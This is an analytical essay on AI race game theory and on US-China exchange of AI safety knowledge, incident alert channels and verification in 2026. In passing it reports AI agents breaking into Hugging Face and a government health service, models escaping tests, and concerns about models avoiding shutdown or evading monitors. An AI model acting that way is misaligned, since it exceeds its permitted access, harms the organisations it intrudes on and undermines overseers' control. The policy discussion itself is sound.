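In the basic model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. An extension that gives the loser's precautions equal weight fits AI better, because a loser's carelessness matters too. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, before anyone had won. In the extension, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. For two fully ignorant states in the first example above, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

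### When rivals can respond to what they learn

Secrecy looks much worse in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can adjust their speed at any moment. In one version of the model, each firm deploys its newest systems after a fixed delay, and its rival can't see them until then. A firm that has promised to go slowly can therefore race for the length of the delay before its rival notices. The rival will then race too, but the first firm keeps its head start.

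How much secrecy an agreement can survive depends on how afraid the firms are. The table applies the paper's formula to the earlier example. One unit of time is a decade, and the hazard is constant once capability passes the safety threshold.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest secrecy that joint pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
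| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

The firms' costs and profits are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact number of months. Firms that are barely willing to slow down need to see each other's work almost immediately, while very frightened firms can tolerate years of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could make its restraint believable by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, track its internal models. Their analysis probably understates the case for doing this because it treats a hidden system as harmless until deployment, and the AI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

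The conflict with Armstrong arises because rivals have different options in each model. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, so a leader that discovers a close rival can't offer restraint in exchange for restraint or punish cheating later. It can only cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so each can slow down on condition that the other does. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model also has states choose once, say that information plays a different role when agreements are possible.

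Even in the Armstrong model, knowledge is more useful when firms can sign contracts. Bova and colleagues considered firms that can promise to give away part of their AI profits, and compared deciding before anyone knows who is ahead with deciding afterwards. When firms knew everyone's position, a wider range of promises was often worth signing. Firms that had signed early rarely wanted to back out once they knew.

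The order of agreement and disclosure therefore matters. If Washington and Beijing revealed their most advanced internal systems before reaching an agreement, and the systems were nearly equal, both sides might speed up. Under an agreement, the same knowledge would help each side trust the other. An inspector might even be able to confirm that both were keeping to an agreed pace of development without revealing to either how close the race was. Much of this information is already public because anyone can test a released model, so the argument applies mainly to unreleased models.

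### Safety methods as a public good

One country can use a safety method without leaving less of it for another. Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that software and algorithms are "non-rival" in this sense, and that basic ideas are public goods. Because others can copy an idea cheaply, the firm that paid for it gets only part of its value, so firms produce too few new ideas. Once an idea exists, it does the most good when everybody has it.

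Sharing a safety method with a rival can also protect the country that shares it, because an AI disaster in China, for example, could hurt Americans too. Suppose two developers each face a separate 10 percent chance of a disaster that would harm them both, for a total risk of 19 percent. One of them finds a method that halves a developer's risk. If it keeps the method to itself, the total falls to 14.5 percent. If it shares the method, the total falls to 9.8 percent, which makes the inventor safer too.

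Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors, argues that openness about source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals are separate choices. In his view, openness about safety techniques and goals looks good for both people alive today and future generations. Openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could tighten the race just before advanced AI arrives. In a tight enough race, a developer could not win if it used any safety method that slowed its work or reduced its system's performance. Bostrom therefore favors partial openness, in which outsiders can help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

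Bostrom was writing in 2017, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest research. Chatham House, a London think tank, recalls that open approaches still seemed to be on the rise that year. Companies published partly out of self-interest, for example to attract talented researchers who wanted to build a reputation. That motive probably still encourages them to publish safety research, but frontier developers now seldom publish the methods behind their best models.

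A rule that forced companies to share every safety method could discourage them from developing new ones. Some of these methods also improve products, and Bostrom notes that companies may invest less in ideas they cannot profit from. Governments could avoid this by paying for the research themselves and giving away the results. Sharing between enemies has some precedent. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) mentions shared safety technologies among Cold War arrangements.

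### When safer technology tempts a rival

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) makes the best case against assuming that safety research always helps. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Each state wants to avoid a disaster, which would hurt both, but also wants to avoid losing the race.

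Safer technology reduces the danger of each deployment, but it also makes deployment more attractive. In one example with a fairly low enmity of 0.3, the states' behavior depends on the chance that an attempt to use the most powerful version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20 percent, both states wait while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, they use the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys the weaker version. If they draw level, both deploy the most powerful one.
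- Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

A safety advance that reduced the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to stop holding back. Each attempt would be safer, but the race as a whole would be more likely to end in disaster. Below 17 percent, any further improvement reduces the overall risk, because neither state is holding back anymore.

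Sharing safety methods is therefore often a better idea between bitter rivals than between mild ones. Bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous technology, in which case making it safer only reduces the danger. Mild rivals are more likely to be holding back out of fear, and a small safety improvement could end that fear while leaving most of the danger in place. This weakens a common objection to helping China with AI safety, because the more hostile one thinks China is, the less likely it is that fear alone is holding it back.

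*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a race with a gap is more dangerous than a level one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance. The paper compares the states to runners near the end of a race. Level runners are unlikely to cheat, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only chance to win. Armstrong's model implies that the level race is more dangerous, because its teams cannot wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two level states can each hope to win later with a version of the technology they understand better.

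In Gan's model, labs that speed up in response to better safety research lose only 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Gan's labs adjust their speed gradually, while the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* switch abruptly from one kind of deployment to another. Gradual adjustment is probably closer to how companies improve a model that is already on sale. An abrupt switch better describes OpenAI's partial pause in training and Anthropic's pause in releases, where a company might go ahead because of a new safeguard. It also fits fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes.

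Stafford and co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or work on making a less powerful version of the AI safer. This is sensible when a rival is clearly holding back from deployment, but it would be reckless as a general policy because nobody knows how safe a system must be before a rival will deploy it. If the rival has already decided to deploy, withholding the method only leaves a dangerous system in use.

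### Warnings about what has gone wrong

A report of a failure can be useful even if it contains no technical secrets. In the earlier example, two developers each face a 10 percent chance of the same failure, and the chance that at least one of them fails is 19 percent. Suppose one has a near miss and warns the other, whose system is easier to fix. If the second developer's risk then falls to 2 percent, the combined risk falls to 11.8 percent, even though the first developer has not yet fixed its own system.

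The second developer might respond to the warning by speeding up. If that raises its risk to 12 percent, the total risk becomes 20.8 percent, and the warning has made things worse.

| Situation | First developer's risk | Second developer's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| After the warning | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| The second developer speeds up | 10% | 12% | 20.8% |
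| It speeds up less, but the first hurries to keep pace | 14% | 6% | 19.2% |

The warning would backfire through the second developer alone only if that developer took enough extra risk to more than cancel its eight-point safety gain. The last row shows an easier way for the warning to do harm. The second developer remains safer than before, but the first takes more risk because it fears the second's new speed. Anyone judging a warning's effects should therefore look at the sender as well as the recipient.

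This kind of backfire seems less likely with a warning than with a safety method. A rival that learns of a new method learns that the technology has become safer, while one that receives a warning learns that it was more dangerous than it thought, and may become more careful even before it finds a fix. The effect could be weak, since volunteers in the racing experiment did not act noticeably more safely when told of a higher risk. But a warning can also help a developer by showing it where to look for the problem, even if the developer isn't alarmed.

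In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered its own models' breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face. The disclosure may have prompted the discovery, though the order of events does not prove it. A description of what the model did and which barrier failed could help a rival government find breaches by its own models. The government would not need the model or the method of training it.

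Companies and governments still have reasons to keep quiet about accidents. Accidents are embarrassing, and a report that a model escaped from a test also reveals that the model is capable of escaping. A useful report would leave out details that help someone repeat an attack, and it should reach the rival before the rival makes the same mistake.

### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds that complete openness would end the race between labs. Suppose every lab published all its capability findings immediately, so that all of them worked from the same frontier. Both of the model's reasons for excessive speed would disappear:

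1. No lab could get ahead of the others, so going faster would not improve its chance at the prize.
2. A lab could arrive a month earlier only by bringing every other lab forward by a month too. It would therefore face all the extra hazard that this created, instead of the third that comes from its own separate program.

The labs would then choose the pace a common rule would set, even with no one enforcing it. In the baseline, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

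This seems to contradict Bostrom's worry that openness could tighten the race, but partial and complete openness have different effects. Partial publication can help a runner-up catch up while there is still a prize to win. In the Armstrong model with an enmity of 1, cutting a lead from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the risk from 70 to 85 percent. Complete and immediate publication removes the possibility of winning. Moving gradually from secrecy to openness could therefore make the race more dangerous before it became safer.

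Real publication would fall short partly because a lab that releases its findings late keeps a head start until it does. With Gan's numbers, a four-month head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 40 percent. The best open models have recently trailed closed ones by about the same four months.

Partial secrecy brings back the race in a similar way. A lab could publish most of its work and keep the most valuable findings, while learning everything that its more honest rivals published. Somebody would have to inspect the labs' private research to prevent this, so openness does not remove the need for verification.

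Gan's result also leaves out foreign rivals and misuse. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the 6 percent figure excludes harm from criminals or hostile governments that use the published findings. Bostrom points out that basic AI research has many applications, so it is hard to publish only the harmless part. Sharing findings only among American labs would keep some of them from foreign users, but the race with China would continue.

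### Sharing frontier models with China

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn that a country losing the race might attack before its rival gained permanent military superiority. They reject AI disarmament because it would also mean giving up AI's medical, scientific and economic benefits. But a finished model is easy to copy, so if each country always gave its best model to the other, the one behind could catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage from being first.

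A country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. To address this, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint lab that would merge leading American and Chinese developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investments to the lab to keep it the best in the world. It would build one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that cannot run many copies.

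A joint lab would remove much of the reason to cut safety, but either government could still take the lab's latest model home and improve it in secret. A better joint lab would give a cheater a better starting point. The plan works only if a secret project could not keep up with the joint lab or if the other side would quickly find it. Finding it quickly would require the same sort of inspection as a slowdown.

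The equal split would also be hard for Washington to accept. If the United States has seven times China's computing capacity, as Wang estimates, an equal split would require it to give up about three sevenths of its capacity. The proposal covers only computing power used to run models, so the actual transfer could be smaller, but it would still work against the purpose of the chip controls.

Sharing a model with one government carries less risk of misuse than publishing it, but it gives thieves a second place to steal it from and gives both countries' militaries its capabilities. Both countries' systems would also share any undetected flaw in the base model.

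*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives some support to helping a rival catch up. If the United States and China are hostile enough, and the laggard is close enough behind to take risks, helping it catch up could make both more careful. Helping a laggard that is too weak to compete would have the opposite effect, because it would give the laggard a reason to start taking risks. The paper also suggests that reducing hostility may work better than adjusting the gap.

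A smaller bargain might be easier to keep. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, it works only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range. The United States might, for example, offer AI tools for medicine in exchange for a Chinese promise not to build systems that improve themselves without human control. China would have to value the tools more than the chance to overtake, and the United States would have to be able to detect a broken promise.

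## Safety exchange between the United States and China

The United States and China exchange AI safety knowledge mostly in public. Researchers in the two countries read each other's papers, run each other's open models and sometimes write papers together. Frontier developers seem to tell their foreign rivals almost nothing about unreleased systems. The Trump administration held its first official talks with Beijing on AI only in September 2026.

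### Papers, models and meetings

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often wrote papers with Americans. It was still first in 2022, the last year in the paper's data.

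A country can rank first with only a few joint papers, though, since most AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign author. The count also classifies researchers by where they work, so a Chinese scientist at Berkeley counts as American. It leaves out help between colleagues who don't publish together.

Newer figures cover AI research in general. WIRED examined the papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found that about 3 percent had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, about the same share as the year before. Joint work had evidently not collapsed by then, although the trend in safety research may have been different.

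Researchers can use published work from the other country without collaborating on it. WIRED also found that researchers at Chinese institutions had used Meta's Llama models in about a hundred of the conference papers, and researchers at American institutions had used Alibaba's Qwen models in several dozen. Safety methods spread between the two countries in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Western labs did much of the early work on RLHF. In 2023 a group at Peking University published a variant, *Safe RLHF*, that scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Bucknall and colleagues, most of whom work in Britain and the United States, cite it in their paper.

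Researchers in the United States can download Kimi K3 and study its inner workings, but researchers in China can't do the same with Anthropic's Claude. The United States therefore gains more from access to China's frontier models than China does from access to American ones. China probably gains more from published safety research, because the field is older in the United States.

Experts also meet in Track II dialogues, where participants do not speak for their governments. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Western and Chinese scientists and has issued several joint statements. At its meeting in Venice, participants identified methods of verifying claims about AI systems as a subject for joint work. The United States and China were also among 30 countries that contributed to the May 2024 interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

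It is hard to tell how much these meetings change what developers do. After several Western companies had published safety frameworks, a think tank under China's industry ministry released voluntary safety commitments, and 17 Chinese companies signed the first batch. The think tank may well have got the idea through such meetings, but its staff could also have read the Western frameworks online.

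### What holds exchange back

An academic who wants to work with a colleague in a rival country usually has to go through several checks. Bucknall and colleagues describe the common ones: whether someone could misuse the results, whether the colleague has military links, whether any name is on a sanctions list, and whether the work involves software or equipment under export control. They complain that few of these checks are tailored to the particular technology. A project on labeling AI-generated pictures could face the same paperwork as one on drawing out a model's most dangerous capabilities, although the second is far more sensitive.

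Other measures restrict people. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics and others over their ties to China. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers connected to institutions that support China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* still described progress in science and technology ties as uneven.

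Companies restrict access and information more than either government does. A safety researcher in China may be unable to send Claude a set of test questions because Anthropic limits access from there. But secrecy about training methods often has little to do with China. A company that hides a training method from Moonshot also hides it from its competitors in California, and would probably do so even if the two countries were allies.

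The quarrel over distillation has made matters worse. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through their outputs, which they said probably had "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

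Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They could defend the technique and still reject the charge of a malicious campaign. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

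For safety, distillation is close to the worst form of exchange. A developer that trains on another model's answers can acquire many of its skills without the monitoring and filters that surround it. Defenses against distillation also hinder legitimate testing, because people distilling a model and people testing it for dangerous behavior both send it a huge number of questions and record the answers. A company that blocks suspicious bulk use from China will therefore block some honest evaluators.

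### The official talks of 2026

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials from the two countries held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration took up the subject at the Beijing summit in May 2026. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". Sheehan writes that the governments agreed to establish a dialogue, but Lim and Kok say that they discussed the idea without formalizing it. By July 21, the two governments were planning to hold the talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to the Washington Examiner's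 *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Asia Times (2026) reported the opposite explanation from Chinese commentators, who said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each side could thus present talking as a sign of strength to its domestic audience, which may have made the talks easier to hold.

On September 20 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a channel for communication rather than a treaty (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He also wanted protocols for the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according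 to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking machines were not part of the talks.

China did not answer the proposal publicly at first. Its commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The setting matters because trade officials are used to exchanging concessions and do not test AI models.

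Both governments announced an agreement on September 26, after Xi's visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

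In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. China's public summary of the agreement mentioned neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

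Three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly hour-long meeting on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but it lists no new AI agreement. The same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

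A day later, Bessent announced the one concrete result, an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways: humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, or nobody may launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

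Bessent's reported remarks and Xinhua's article do not mention any exchange of testing practices in Shenzhen. Such an exchange was the part of the November agenda most useful for alignment, because a human who approves an attack cannot tell whether the AI system recommending it works as its makers intended. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would trigger an alert

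The two governments have agreed to an incident channel but have not said which events should trigger it, who will staff it, or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the lack of defined triggers on the day of the announcement, and the triggers were still unclear in mid-November.

Bessent has described two different thresholds. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The table shows how each threshold applies to two real incidents and two invented ones.

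| Incident | Does it threaten national security? | Is it a serious incident with the country's own model? |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents breaks into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Unclear, because the victim was a company | Yes |
| An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service (June 2026) | Perhaps Australia's | Probably, though OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records |
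| Criminals use a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to shut down American hospitals (invented) | Yes | Unclear, because nobody in China controls the copy |
| Thieves steal an unreleased American model (invented) | Yes | Perhaps, although the model itself did nothing wrong |

The hospital case shows that Beijing can't warn Washington about the misuse of a Chinese model if neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government knows about it, and no definition can change that. With closed models, the company learns of misuse first and has to tell its own government before that government can tell anyone else. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, noted that the private sector had no part in the plan.

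One purpose of an alert is to prevent mistaken retaliation. If an American model breaks into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, China may think it is under attack. The United States could quickly explain that nobody ordered the intrusion. A 2024 proposal in Lawfare gives a military example, in which an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Such an alert has to arrive within minutes or hours but needs little technical detail.

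The second job is to help the other country avoid the same failure, which can take weeks and requires much more detail. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would cover both jobs. The governments would agree on definitions, routinely share information, notify each other of incidents and review each incident afterward. Public descriptions of the new channel emphasize notification, but most of the benefit for alignment would come from the reviews.

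The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defense ministries. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram argues that a dedicated channel would be faster and more resilient, with better protocols and staff who understand the technology. But a channel is useful only if someone answers, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new mechanism could work without strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerability. He suggested named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures, which would settle much of what is now undefined about it.

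### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to decide which safety research two rivals can safely do together. They look for four risks:

1. The work could advance the frontier, making the most powerful AI systems more capable everywhere.
2. It could help the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
3. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the defenses of a power grid.
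4. It could open a way to do harm, for example by letting a partner hide a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these to four areas of research: verification (checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware), protocols (written rules and good practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research), and evaluation (finding out what a system can do and how safely it behaves).

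| | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, especially with chips and data centers | A hidden backdoor could let a cheater pass inspection |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Little, though a country may bend standards to its own advantage |
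| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but partners could notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse computers or tamper with software |
| Evaluation | Indirectly, if developers train to beat the tests | Serious for methods that draw out hidden abilities | Serious for tests of cyberattack skills, for example | Small for shared question sets, larger for joint tests of real models |

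Protocols are well suited to exchange because they mostly write down what both sides already know. The two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident, for instance, without revealing their training methods. The main danger is political, because countries sometimes use technical standards to favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese firms' influence over some telecommunications standards, though they consider such misuse exceptional.

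Verification does well for a different reason. In their example, an evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier checks whether the developer used a particular dataset. The verifier learns whether one claim is true, and the two countries can choose that claim in advance. The Open Skies Treaty worked in a similar way. Its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution.

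The table also shows that verification carries risks. Designing a device to monitor chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and an inspector counting processors in a data center may see how the building is guarded. A secret backdoor would be worse than no verification, because the honest country would relax while the other cheated. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders who find flaws, which probably makes the risks manageable without eliminating them.

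The test leaves out the benefit of each kind of work, which the paper does not try to measure. Protocols may be low in risk partly because they add little new knowledge. Applying Sheehan's rule about a method that adds 25 percent to safety and 2 percent to capability requires estimating both numbers, and assessing the four risks helps mainly with the second. A government that picked only the lowest-risk projects could end up with many exchanges that do very little to improve safety.

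One item on Bessent's November agenda, rules for reporting incidents, is a protocol and should be easy to share. The other, ways of testing models before release, falls under evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder areas. Testers need to see a model's best performance, and the techniques for getting it can also make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to develop that skill a way to measure progress.

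Some kinds of evaluation are much easier for the United States and China to share than others. The two countries could start by checking whether test results are reliable, for example by finding out if a model saw the questions during training. They could also use the same testing software, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, without revealing the sensitive tests they run on it. Tests for false or biased answers are also easier to share because they reveal little about national defenses.

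Sheehan wants the two countries to compare how they test AI models for two much more dangerous abilities, discovering new pathogens and deliberately escaping human control. Escape seems like the better place to begin, because a detailed pathogen test might help someone make a weapon. A test of whether a model tries to avoid shutdown involves fewer military secrets and concerns a failure that neither government wants. Even that test could reveal how to make a model better at evading its monitors, so officials might share which behaviors they look for before sharing how they provoke them.

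### The nuclear-lock precedent

In the early 1960s, at the height of the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from a lower chance of accidental escalation, and that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

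The lock passes all four parts of the test. It makes no bomb more powerful, it gave the Soviet Union no military advantage over the United States, and its basic design exposed no important secrets. Soviet engineers could build their own, so they needed no American parts or access to American weapons. This is good evidence that rivals can share safety technology while they threaten each other with destruction.

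AI offers few safety measures that can be shared with a rival as safely as the lock on a nuclear weapon. A lock is a separate part that engineers can add to a finished weapon. If anything, it makes the weapon slightly slower to fire, so nobody worried that sharing one would help the Soviet Union win a war. Most alignment methods change the model itself and often make it more useful. RLHF, for example, helped turn erratic text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

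With nuclear weapons, the American government also had a working lock to share. No one has a reliable way to align an advanced AI system, so the United States and China would be sharing unfinished research, which is harder to explain in a document and to separate from the models it concerns. Companies own much of this research. The government controlled its nuclear weapons and their locks, but it would need OpenAI's help to share OpenAI's monitoring system.

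The precedent for sharing safety technology is weaker still with China. When China asked for help in the early 1990s with locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapon design. The basic idea behind the locks had not changed, but the technology had become more complicated and harder to share without revealing secrets. If AI safety methods develop in the same way, the simplest ones will be the easiest to share, and waiting will make sharing harder.

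Standards for protecting model weights from theft may be the closest match to the nuclear lock. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on general security methods while each keeps its own arrangements secret, as they already do with encryption. Both countries would gain if criminals found it harder to steal an unreleased model. But stronger security would also hinder an intelligence agency that hopes to steal the rival's models, and the nuclear lock created no real conflict of this kind.

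### Safety in parallel, binding deals or no talks

In the approach Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country acts on AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two share what helps both do this better. He doubts that a binding agreement is possible now and would treat one as a bonus. He thinks it matters much more that each country learns to build AI safely than that the two agree to do the same things.

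The exchanges would also show each government what the other is doing. Sheehan expects leaders who have no information to assume that their rival is ignoring safety in a reckless race. The two sides don't need to trust each other to learn from the exchanges. An American official can't just believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but can soon learn from detailed questions whether the counterpart has thought about it and knows how to test for it. The answers are useful evidence of competence, but much weaker evidence of what a company will do when a rival is about to release a better model.

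People who want binding agreements think verification is the most important problem. Anthropic's idea of a joint pause by labs in several countries depends on it, and so do Amodei's hopes for coordination with authoritarian governments. If two governments would each slow down only if the other did, teaching both of them better testing methods will not slow either. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough. It would help most if developers are careless because they don't know how to be careful, and much less if they know how but can't delay without falling behind.

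The opposite criticism is that talks leak technology. Bucknall and colleagues take this seriously, but their test suggests that the danger depends on the subject. Discussing how to define an incident gives away almost nothing, while demonstrating how to draw out a model's hidden hacking skills gives away a lot that can't be taken back. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the countries might begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. A few supervised conversations of that kind would add little to what China can already learn from published papers and, if the American accusations are right, from distillation.

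A third group worries that Beijing will offer cooperation on safety in return for chips. Sheehan shares this worry and says the United States should walk away if chips are all Chinese officials want. Beijing has a motive to seek such a deal. Stanciuc describes export controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, and Lim and Kok report that China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Greer's refusal to discuss chips was consistent with Sheehan's advice, but holding the AI talks alongside trade negotiations makes that advice harder to follow.

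The rule makes a binding agreement harder to reach. A country that is behind will probably want something in return for promising not to catch up, and chips are what China most obviously lacks. Sheehan argues against such a trade because safety takes sustained effort, which a government will not make if it regards safety as a favor to someone else. This argument is convincing for alignment research, because no inspector can measure how hard a lab is trying, but less convincing for a limit on the size of training runs, which inspectors might be able to check. If the two governments do bargain, they should bargain over things they can measure and keep the exchange of safety methods separate.

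Even the modest approach is moving slowly for now. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult. This difficulty is a reason to start with parallel safety, but it would be a poor reason to stop there if the dialogue produces no exchange of testing methods and the next serious accident brings no alert.

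### Has reduced exchange harmed safety?

Nobody has yet shown that reduced exchange between the two countries has made AI less safe, and public exchange on safety may not have fallen at all. China remained American researchers' top foreign partner through most of the China Initiative, and joint work at NeurIPS held steady from 2024 to 2025. Both findings predate the autumn of 2026, when the distillation dispute became an official accusation.

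Medical research gives some reason to expect that reducing scientific exchange with China could harm AI safety research. Ruixue Jia and three co-authors compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed Chinese ties in 2018, the research output of those with Chinese partners fell relative to that of the others. But AI researchers rely less on shared laboratories and samples and post most of their papers online for free, so they may find it easier to continue their work separately.

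Methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests have been public for years, and Chinese researchers have helped to develop them. A lack of access to safety knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain why Kimi K3 would attack a computer network. Its developer, Moonshot, more likely gave refusals a low priority, lacked the staff or computing power to do better, or expected users to remove any safeguards from an open model anyway.

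The damage is more likely to come from knowledge that the two countries have never shared. Frontier companies learn the most about dangerous behavior from unreleased models and from accidents in their own tests, such as the Hugging Face breach. This loss will not appear as a drop in joint papers, because there was no earlier exchange to decline.

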